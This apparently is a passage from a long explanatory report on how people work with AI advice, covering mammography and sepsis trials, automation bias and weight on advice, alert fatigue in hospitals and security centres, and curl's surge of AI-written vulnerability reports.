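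Even a cautious interpretation of the trial favours the AI, since the radiologists missed no more cancers than usual, raised no more false alarms and did a little over half of the reading.

### Sepsis alerts and deaths

An alert saves a life only if staff respond in time with a treatment that works, so the best test is whether fewer patients die. The largest recent randomised trial, SCREEN, covered 60,055 admissions to hospital wards in Saudi Arabia. Its alert used a simple rule, not machine learning, and warned staff when a patient had at least two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered mental state) within 12 hours.

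The alerts first ran silently in the background on every ward, and the wards then switched to visible alerts in a random order. In this *stepped-wedge* design, every ward eventually gets the alerts, but the visible alerts come later on average. According to Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days with visible alerts and 3.1% without them. After statistical adjustment for the ward and the period, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts, with a plausible range of 7% to 23%.

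The trial ran from 2019 to 2021, and 11.8% of the patients with visible alerts had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. The patients with visible alerts should therefore have had a higher raw death rate, so an adjustment in the alerts' favour is reasonable, but the whole benefit depends on the statistical model correcting by the right amount. Extra treatment can also harm people who didn't need it, and the same analysis found that more patients with visible alerts started dialysis or similar kidney treatment (4.5% against 3.6%) and more had infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic treatment.

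The evidence that machine-learning alerts speed up treatment is stronger than the evidence that they save lives. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had the alert, compared with about 60% when they did not. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* notes that the evidence on deaths comes from studies without randomisation. One of them compared death rates before and after a hospital introduced an alert, and found that the rate fell by 17% in relative terms after adjusting for changes in patients, seasons and long-term trends. Kshatri cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies of emergency-department sepsis alerts of all kinds, in which deaths were 19% lower with the alerts.

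Randomised trials have mostly been too small to check such figures. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) describes a trial in which a language model gave doctors quick feedback on whether their sepsis care met an American quality standard. Clinical Trials Arena reports that compliance was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it, but that deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. The trial had 301 patients, but if 10% of patients die, a trial needs about 5,800 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8.5%.

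An earlier trial of 1,377 patients, *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, had the same difficulty. Paging doctors whose patients were about to miss a treatment deadline raised the share of patients who received the recommended care from 17% to 23%, but the death rate was almost the same with the pages (8.4%) as without them (8.3%). Veeva lists *sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients*, a randomised trial with 25,668 participants in four groups, which is large enough to detect a fall in deaths of that size if about one in ten participants dies.

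### Why people with an AI can do worse than the AI alone

The pattern in the AMIE study is common. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, which means that the average assisted person outperformed about 70% of unassisted people. Only 171 of the results also included the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse, by 0.35, than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

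That second figure probably exaggerates the loss a little, because the comparison is with whichever of the person and the AI scored higher in the same experiment, and the higher of two noisy scores tends to be partly luck. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for this analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. However, their 2024 analysis of 106 experiments found a similar pattern using conventional methods and almost entirely different studies.

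When an AI is usually right, a person who reviews its answers can lower the score, largely because there are more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. Suppose the AI is right in 73 of 100 cases. If the person corrects 8 of the 27 wrong answers and spoils 12 of the 73 right ones, the final score is 69. This person has some skill, since they changed 30% of the wrong answers and only 16% of the right ones. The scores match an example in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), in which people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

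If an AI is right with probability a, a person improves on it only when the fraction of its wrong answers they correct is more than a/(1 − a) times the fraction of its right answers they spoil. That ratio is 2.7 for an AI that is right 73% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. This is the base-rate problem again, because the person is trying to detect errors that are rare. As the AI improves, a person who changes its answers has to become much better at spotting its mistakes to avoid making the results worse.

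The phishing trial shows the same effect, although it had no group for the agent alone. The trial set the agent's precision and recall at 80%, so of every 100 emails it flagged, 80 were malicious. The aware analysts would have thrown out about 10 of those 80, along with about 9 of the 20 false alarms. Under the trial's scoring, where a malicious email was worth four points and a harmless one worth one, accepting every flag without human review would have scored higher. The right weights may be different in practice, since blocking a customer's genuine email can be expensive. Microsoft's customers may also want a person to be responsible for the decision.

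People working with AI do better when they know something the AI doesn't. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 analysis, people with AI beat the better of the two working alone by 0.46 when the person was the stronger partner, and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses were in tasks where people made decisions and the gains were in tasks where they created something. Triage is mostly decisions, the less promising kind of task. But in both the AMIE study and the Madrid simulation, the AI helped most clearly by adding the right diagnosis to a list, which is closer to creating than deciding.

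Dividing the work also seems to help. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task than when they worked on the same part, though they warn that other features of those experiments might explain this. MASAI also divided the work, with the AI deciding which mammograms got a second reader and radiologists deciding which women to call back for more tests. Radiologists didn't have to accept or overrule an AI diagnosis on every image, although the AI's marks on suspicious areas may still have influenced them. The trial had no group in which the AI read alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists and the AI together did better than the AI alone would have.

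## How does seeing the AI's answer change human judgement?

A doctor who changes a diagnosis after seeing an AI's suggestion may be using new evidence well or deferring too much to the AI. The change alone doesn't show which, so to measure bias we first need to know how much the suggestion should have changed the doctor's judgement.

### How far to move

Suppose a clinician thinks a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia, and an AI then flags the patient's chest X-ray. The AI has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, so a flag is 8 times as likely for a patient with pneumonia as for one without (a likelihood ratio of 8). This raises the clinician's odds from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of about 47%. A clinician who moves from 10% to 47% has used the AI correctly. Moving to 80% would be over-reliance, and stopping at 20% would ignore most of the evidence. If the AI had not flagged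 the X-ray, the probability should have fallen to about 2%.

The 47% figure depends on the AI's errors being unrelated to the clinician's own reasons for suspicion. If both are reacting to the same faint shadow, the flag partly repeats evidence the clinician has already counted, and the correct figure is below 47%.

A person can be right to update on an AI's answer and still end up wrong, so a change from a right answer to a wrong one doesn't prove bias. Suppose a person working alone is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, an AI is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. If the person always adopts the AI's answer, then in every 100 cases they will, on average, correct 27 of their own mistakes and change 7 of their own right answers to wrong ones, which raises their accuracy from 70% to 90%.

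When the AI's answer is a number, researchers measure its influence with *weight on advice*:

weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI estimates 40%, and the pathologist settles on 35%, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If we treat the AI's flag on the X-ray as advice of 100%, the correct move to 47% has a weight of 0.41, and the move to 80% has a weight of 0.78.

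The best weight depends on who is more accurate. If the two estimates have independent errors, and neither tends to be too high or too low, the most accurate average puts this weight on the AI:

best weight = (person's typical error)² / [(person's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

The weight a person gives the AI's answer should be 0.5 when the two are equally accurate, 0.8 when the AI's typical error is half the person's, and 0.2 when it is twice the person's. A junior doctor should therefore give the same AI more weight than a senior doctor should.

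*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average, which is too little if the adviser is as good as they are. In another study it cites, general practitioners who saw an AI's estimates of cancer risk moved about 54% of the way. This fraction is undefined when the person and the AI agree from the start. Many researchers also replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, which hides cases where people moved away from the advice or overshot it.

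### Four ways to go wrong

People can anchor on the AI's answer and give its advice too much weight, or anchor on their own first answer and give the advice too little. The doctors in the AMIE study who kept to their own first lists were anchoring on their own answers.

Automation bias causes either *errors of commission*, in which somebody acts on a wrong answer, or *errors of omission*, in which somebody misses a real case because the system raised no alert. An unnecessary biopsy after a false alarm is an error of commission. The analysts who overlooked phishing emails that Microsoft's agent had cleared made errors of omission. Omissions are harder to study in the field because nobody rechecks a case that neither the system nor the person flagged.

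Rosbach and colleagues measured both anchoring and errors of commission. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI, a working system, was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The experts' final estimates depended almost as much on the AI's estimates as on their own earlier ones, and were more accurate overall than when they worked alone.

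One kind of genetic test requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert whose earlier estimate had been on the correct side of that threshold moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also was. Rosbach and colleagues call this automation bias, and similar studies in other medical specialties found rates of 6% to 11%. But somebody with no bias can produce such a rate, as the example of the 70% person and the 90% AI shows. Some of the experts would also have crossed the threshold without the AI, since people rarely give the same estimate twice. The study can't show how many, because nobody repeated the task unaided.

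Each expert judged half of the images under time pressure. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, and experts gave the AI's figure more weight. Some of that extra reliance is sensible, because their own rushed estimates deserve less weight. More experienced experts, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less.

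### The mammography experiment of 2023

The starkest results come from an experiment that predates today's AI systems. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. A grade suggestion, supposedly from an AI, accompanied each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, twelve were wrong. The numbers of readers in each group come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America:

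| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A reader who accepted four out of five suggestions regardless of the image would score 80% when the suggestions were right and at most 20% when they were wrong. The inexperienced radiologists' results were close to this. The very experienced ones agreed with 82% of the right suggestions and at most 55% of the wrong ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. Their accuracy was still 37 points lower when the suggestions were wrong.

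The experiment compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, but nobody graded the images without suggestions. The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers therefore combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and the harm alone must be smaller unless correct suggestions gave no help. The readers also saw ten correct suggestions in a row first, which probably encouraged trust, before the main set, where 30% of the suggestions were wrong.

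### Later trials with wrong advice

Language models give reasons along with their answers, and the reasons might make mistakes easier to spot or more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three cases.

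The physicians given flawed recommendations scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after adjustment (plausible range 8 to 20). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76% of cases, against 90%. These averages include three cases with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the adjusted gap in reasoning scores was about 28 points on the cases with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, so the effect was probably larger among those who did.

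*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents (doctors training as specialists) on 15 invented breast cases. Each case was a written report, not an image, and included the AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Every resident saw some estimates that matched expert opinion and others that were off by 33 to 80 percentage points.

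Wrong AI estimates cut the share of correct management decisions (whether to do a biopsy, for example) from 77% to 45% among the ten residents in their early years. Among the ten advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, it barely changed, from 91% to 89%. In cancer cases, the early residents chose the right management 48% of the time when the AI's estimate was too low, compared with 92% when it was right. The early residents were somewhat suspicious of the wrong estimates, giving them a median confidence of 3 out of 5, but the advanced residents gave them a median of 1.

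The cases came from ChatGPT, and two radiologists set the correct answers, so the study measures how residents respond to a written report rather than how they read images. It also has no unaided condition, and neither do the trial in Pakistan and the 2023 experiment.

Studies that do include one find smaller effects on accuracy. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that wrong AI feedback on X-rays lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers, but that the feedback overall helped both groups even though the model was poor. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without an AI. On scans where the AI had marked harmless features, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion 19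 times out of 30 without the AI and 7 times out of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times out of 30 in both cases. Part of the inexperienced readers' shift may be justified, since a mark from a useful detector should raise suspicion at least slightly.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describe a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect support made people less accurate than they were unaided. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, because a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased model answers removed much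 of the gain.

### A hospital trial that found no trace of the AI

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for the same effect in real consultations. PreA, a chatbot built on a small OpenAI model, interviewed patients on their phones before they saw a specialist at one of two Chinese hospitals. It then wrote a report with one to three possible diagnoses, each with evidence for and against. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA alone, to use it with a helper, or not to use it. The 111 specialists knew whether they had a PreA report but not whether the patient had received help using it.

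Tao and colleagues trained a classifier on some of the specialists' notes to distinguish patients who had used PreA from those who hadn't. It did no better than chance on the remaining notes, which suggests that the specialists weren't adopting PreA's content. Their diagnoses, test orders and treatments also didn't differ detectably between the two groups. Consultations were 29% shorter with PreA, averaging 3.1 minutes instead of 4.4.

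This is evidence that doctors don't copy whatever an AI shows them, but it is weaker evidence that the AI had no influence. The classifier used 876 notes and could detect only a general pattern, so it might not detect an influence that changed only a few diagnoses in a hundred. The specialists also reported some influence. Of the 72 who found PreA useful for decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features.

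About two-thirds of the specialists' diagnoses agreed with PreA's, and most of the rest had no note to compare. Nobody can tell how many would have agreed if the specialists hadn't seen PreA's reports, because PreA wrote none for the control patients.

A lack of influence isn't necessarily good either. Experts who didn't know the source of each diagnosis rated PreA's at 4.5 out of 5 and the specialists' at 2.5. The specialists' score was low partly because some had left the field blank. But if PreA's diagnoses were often better, specialists who ignored them were anchoring on their own views.

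### Why experiments and hospitals disagree

The most important difference between the laboratory studies and the hospital trials is probably how often the AI is wrong. Researchers planted errors in 30% to 50% of cases in the laboratory studies. In the 2023 experiment, inexperienced readers were 60 points more accurate when the AI's advice was right than when it was wrong. If 30% of the suggestions are wrong, their accuracy is 18 points lower than with a system that never errs. If 3% are wrong, it is about 2 points lower, which a hospital trial could easily fail to detect. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI support missed no more cancers than usual, but the AI could still have had a large effect on their judgement of the few mammograms it got wrong.

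Rare errors may also be harder to catch. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026), people triaged simulated security alerts with an AI's recommendations, and many who saw a run of correct recommendations drifted towards accepting everything. If errors are rarer in the field than in an experiment, people could accept a larger share of them there, even though the total harm is lower.

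Doctors also have different information in written cases and real consultations. A written case gives the doctor the same facts as the AI and perhaps twelve minutes to think about them. The specialists in the PreA trial spent about 15 seconds on the report and then talked to the patient, which gave them the independent evidence a person needs to catch a mistake. They were also responsible for what happened next, whereas a wrong answer about an invented patient harms nobody.

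Finally, experimenters know which advice is wrong because they planted the errors. Tao and colleagues had no list of PreA's errors, so their trial can't show how specialists responded to them. Field studies can also miss slower changes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so other changes may explain the drop, but a single-session experiment could not have detected it.

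Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task often don't show when AI is useful to clinicians. In the PreA trial, for example, the clearest benefit was time saved. But saving time doesn't make up for wrong diagnoses that go unnoticed, so an evaluation needs to measure accuracy and reliance as well as practical benefits such as time.

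### What the remedies cost

A remedy for over-reliance can make results worse. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and people accept six of its ten wrong answers. A warning that cuts this to three prevents three errors. But if the warning also leads people to replace five right answers with wrong ones, they make two more errors overall. The warning would still look successful in a trial that plants only wrong answers and counts how many of them people catch.

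**Recording one's own judgement first** is the remedy with the best trial behind it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American physicians either to see an AI's analysis of a case before giving their own or to write their own first. The AI, a customised GPT-4, then listed points of agreement and disagreement.

Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, and those who wrote their own first scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. Both scores were higher than the 75% the second group had scored before seeing the AI's answer. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 9 points higher (plausible range 1 to 16). The AI alone scored 87%, so anchoring on it mostly helped in this trial. Nobody planted errors in the AI's answers, so the trial can't show whether writing first protects people when the AI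 is wrong.

Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's took physicians 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds excluding those who didn't follow the instructions. That delay is negligible compared with a month of laboratory work, but 92 seconds would add about a sixth to a nine-minute review of a security alert. Writing first also records the person's initial answer, which is needed to calculate weight on advice.

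The AI also anchored on the physician's answers. It was told to analyse each case independently, but it received those answers in the same message. In the cases Everett and colleagues checked, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. An AI giving a second opinion shouldn't see the first one, and running its analysis separately would fix this with little extra effort.

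An AI can point to evidence, such as a region of an image or a line in a log, and leave the conclusion to the person. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed their grades after seeing an AI's output. Some said it had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When residents changed their confidence but not their grade, trust was the main reason. Hiding the AI's conclusion should still help people notice what they overlooked while removing much of the blind trust, but this is an inference and does not come from a trial.

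Hiding the AI's verdict may not slow analysts much, since most of the speed gain in the phishing trial came from skipping emails, not from reading the agent's advice. But analysts who know the agent ordered the queue can still partly infer its verdict from an email's position. PreA took a middle course by listing evidence for and against each diagnosis. Its designers also showed the report on the patient's phone so that doctors couldn't paste it into their notes, which may partly explain the null result.

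Liu and colleagues report that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. A model that has reached a wrong conclusion will usually still give reasons for it. In the radiography study, heatmaps showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the AI tended to make people less sure of their diagnosis, whether or not they should have been. Liu and colleagues also note that people defer more when an answer is hard to check. An explanation is more likely to help if it makes checking quicker, for example by naming the log entry behind an alert, than if it only makes the answer sound reasonable.

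**Stated confidence.** Dratsch suggested showing users how probable each of the AI's outputs is. In principle, this is what the clinician with the 10% estimate needs, but the number has to be right. The early residents in the breast study saw a precise percentage on every case and followed it even when it was badly wrong. A language model's wording may also sound more confident than is justified. In the simulation by Malamas and Koutras, people accepted assertive recommendations more often than hedged ones, and a mixture of confident and cautious recommendations made them think longer.

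That study is weak support for any particular design. It describes patterns but gives little indication of how large they are, and some participants were not professional analysts. It also reports that people who met misleading recommendations early stayed sceptical even after the AI improved, but every participant saw the same alerts in the same order. Perhaps only some of them noticed the early errors. If the effect is real, people may ignore a system's correct advice for weeks because it admitted uncertainty on its first day.

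The planted errors misled the physicians in Pakistan even though they had taken 20 hours of AI training. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Cusacovich and colleagues cite work suggesting that physicians benefit more from language models after such training, but that doesn't establish whether they catch more mistakes. Telling people what attitude to take toward AI seems to have little effect. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study in mammography, found no significant difference among four groups that received different messages about AI before reading mammograms.

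Knowledge of the subject protects people better from the AI's mistakes. The advanced breast-imaging residents and the very experienced aneurysm readers hardly changed their judgements when the AI was wrong, although the veterans in the 2023 experiment did. That knowledge takes years to acquire, and the people who have it may gain least from the AI when it is right, as the specialists did in the rare blood disease study.

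## What happens when hypotheses arrive faster than people can check them?

Most experiments on over-reliance give people time to consider every answer the AI offers. Analysts, doctors and software maintainers often don't have that time, so some hypotheses can go unchecked. People who have seen many false alerts can also learn to respond to fewer of them, or to look less carefully, even when they have time. Hiring more staff helps with the overload but may do little about this habit.

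### The arithmetic of overload

Suppose a team receives 100 alerts a day, 10 of them real, and can check 40. If it picks at random, it finds 4 of the 10 on average. If the system starts raising 200 alerts a day of the same quality, 20 are real and the team still finds 4. The number found is the number of checks multiplied by precision, so extra alerts matter only if they change the precision:

| Alerts a day | Real | Found in 40 checks | Real but unchecked |
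|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 200, extra ones equally good | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 200, extra ones all false | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 200, extra ones twice as good | 30 | 6 | 24 |

In the last row, the team finds 50% more cases but leaves four times as many real alerts unchecked. Random picking is the worst case, but with a good enough ranking, the team would check the 40 most likely alerts each day, and extra alerts would do no harm.

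Taking alerts in order of arrival is no better, because the queue grows. At 100 alerts a day, the team falls 60 further behind each day. After a month 1,800 are waiting, so a new alert waits 45 days. At 200 a day, the wait after a month is 120 days. The attacker at Capita had an administrator's account within four and a half hours, so for a security team, investigating an alert that late is the same as missing it.

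### How people learn to ignore alarms

The *cry-wolf effect* is the tendency to respond less to an alarm after it has been wrong. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) describes the effect as well established for audible and visual alarms, and adds that false alarms may also make people worse at the task the alarm interrupts.

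One form of it is *probability matching*, in which people answer alarms about as often as alarms have turned out to be real. If one alarm in ten is real, a perfect matcher answers one in ten. Someone who can't tell the real alarms from the false ones would catch only 10% of the real cases. In the example above, that person would make 10 checks a day, find one real case and leave 30 checks unused. This is usually a bad policy. If finding a real case is worth the effort of 20 checks, every alarm with a 10% chance of being real is worth answering while there is time.

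People also look less carefully for things they rarely find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. The volunteers were not professional screeners, but the task resembles checking baggage or medical scans, where targets are also rare.

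The low-prevalence effect is separate from base-rate neglect. The Harvard doctors who answered 95% didn't account for the disease being rare, while Wolfe's volunteers had learnt that tools were rare and searched less well as a result. Inattention also adds to the losses from overload. If the team with 40 checks overlooks 16% of the real cases it examines, it finds about 3.4 a day instead of 4.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

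Hospital software commonly warns doctors when they prescribe two drugs that interact, or a drug the patient is allergic to. Ancker and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, meaning they dismissed the warning and carried on.

Frequent overrides don't prove that doctors have alert fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision. Alerts can also be useful even when doctors dismiss most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which reported better prescribing with alerts. Only ten measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. These counts don't show how large the benefits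 were, and studies of alerts that had no effect may be less likely to be published.

Lack of time doesn't seem to fully explain the overrides. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system where 53,106 pop-up alerts a month took about 71 hours of staff time. That is less than five seconds per alert, though the time may be this short because staff don't read the alerts.

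Ancker and colleagues tried to distinguish overload from *desensitisation*, the gradual fading of a response to the same alert. They used the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders (to offer a vaccine, for example) and 326,000 drug alerts between 2010 and mid-2013. If overload is the problem, clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they have more work, more complex patients or more uninformative alerts. If desensitisation is the problem, they should respond well to a new reminder at first and then less over time.

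The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each extra reminder per visit, and another 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of their reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference.

If each extra reminder caused the 30% drop in acceptance, adding reminders could reduce the total number accepted. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit might accept 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. At five per visit, the same clinician would accept about 10%, or 0.5 per visit. But the study only compared clinicians with one another, and those who got more reminders may have differed in other ways.

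The test of desensitisation was weaker. Only six new reminders had enough data, and responses declined for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients who came later in the season had had the vaccine elsewhere. But the clinicians already received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have stopped paying attention before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

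### What happens when hospitals remove alerts

If uninformative alerts are the problem, removing them should make people respond better to the rest. One hospital in Ancker and colleagues' review of earlier work removed its irrelevant drug alerts, and its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. The acceptance rate doubled, from 7% to 14%, but this could happen without anyone paying more attention. If pharmacists accept 7 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always dismissed, they accept 7 of the remaining 50, which is 14%. To show that attention improved, a study has to track how people respond to the alerts that were kept.

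*Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger cut in alerts at a Japanese university hospital. In a survey that only a quarter of the invited doctors answered, 81% of respondents said there were too many alerts, and 55% said they sometimes dismissed them unread. The hospital then removed two types of alert, one for powerful drugs and one for prescriptions of seven or more drugs, which together had interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month.

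According to the study's abstract, prescribing did not change significantly, but the detailed results include a statistically significant rise of about half a percentage point in the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs when the alert disappeared. Prescriptions of powerful drugs became gradually less common. The researchers observed no harm to patients, but the alert, which doctors had ranked as the second most problematic, may still have been influencing a few of them. The study did not measure whether doctors read the remaining alerts more carefully.

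More recent attempts to reduce alerts leave the same gap. *Alert burden when monitoring patients’ vital signs continuously at home* reports that stricter thresholds, combined with a minimum duration, cut alerts from 74 to 5 per patient per day, but the study can't show whether the remaining alerts still catch the patients who are getting worse. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* notes that grading alerts by severity, and using machine learning to suppress those a doctor would probably dismiss, have worked only in single-site studies.

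### Unexamined alerts in security operations

Surveys suggest that security teams receive more alerts than they can check. In *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, Fuchs (2026) reports that a large company gets more than 3,000 alerts a day. He cites a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which two-thirds of security operations centre (SOC) teams could not keep pace. He also reports that many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated.

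Those figures are plausible but hard to interpret. People who answer a survey are estimating how much work they didn't do, and "investigated" can mean anything from a glance to a forensic examination. Ignoring half of the alerts is also harmless if none of them needed investigating. Records of response times, like Capita's, are better evidence. Surveys of fatigue can also understate the problem. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant reported no fatigue from poor alerts because staff had stopped relying on them.

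In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 analysts at a European security operations center (SOC) six cases drawn from its own alarms. They asked the analysts to decide whether each case was a real security problem and explain why. The analysts decided correctly 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly.

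One possible reason is that analysts judge an alarm by what similar alarms usually turn out to be. This would work on familiar false alarms but fail on an attack that resembles one. Analysts would also log wrong reasons, which colleagues may later use to adjust the detection rules. The study can't confirm this explanation because it covered six cases at one SOC and did not vary the analysts' workload.

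### curl's year of reports

A flood of poor hypotheses can turn into a flood of good ones without getting easier to manage, as happened at the curl project. From 2019, curl ran a *bug bounty*, paying rewards for reports of vulnerabilities. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000, according to daniel.haxx.se, the blog of curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg.

By mid-2025, about a fifth of the reports submitted to curl's bug bounty were *AI slop*, fluent text with no real finding behind it, according to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026). *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one that described a function that didn't exist and a crash that never happened. The share of reports that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities fell below 5% (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *Copilot or Culprit?*), and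 the project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

AI tools were already useful to curl when skilled people used them. In October 2025 the team finished checking 809 possible faults that two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, had listed, and about 15% were real problems (Stenberg's weekly email of 17 October 2025).

The reports changed in March 2026. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written in April, put the share of reports that were confirmed vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, at least as high as before AI reports began, and the volume of reports at about twice the 2025 rate. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who sent junk hoping for money. But AI models were improving in the same months, so it isn't clear how much ending the bounty contributed.

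Better reports made more work for curl's maintainers. Suppose they received 100 reports over some period in 2025, 5 of them real, and needed one hour to reject each false report and eight to deal with each real one. That comes to 135 hours. Now suppose the volume doubles, 16% of the reports are real, and each false report takes three hours to reject because it is more convincing. The 168 false reports would take 504 hours and the 32 real ones 256, for a total of 760. A team with only 135 hours would deal with about 6 of the 32 real reports, compared with 5 before. The other 26 would wait in the queue, and attackers with the same AI tools could find the same flaws in the meantime.

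The hours in this example are invented, but Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours to days and that better ones take longer. According to his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), once a report is confirmed, the team also has to judge the flaw's importance, write a patch (which reporters rarely supply), find out when the flaw entered the code and publish an advisory. By May the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on them.

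The project then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes immediate relief among the maintainers, who went back to reviewing new features and fixing the documentation. No emergency forced them to break the pause. When it ended, it was unclear whether attackers had benefited, and Stenberg expected a wave of delayed reports, many of them duplicates.

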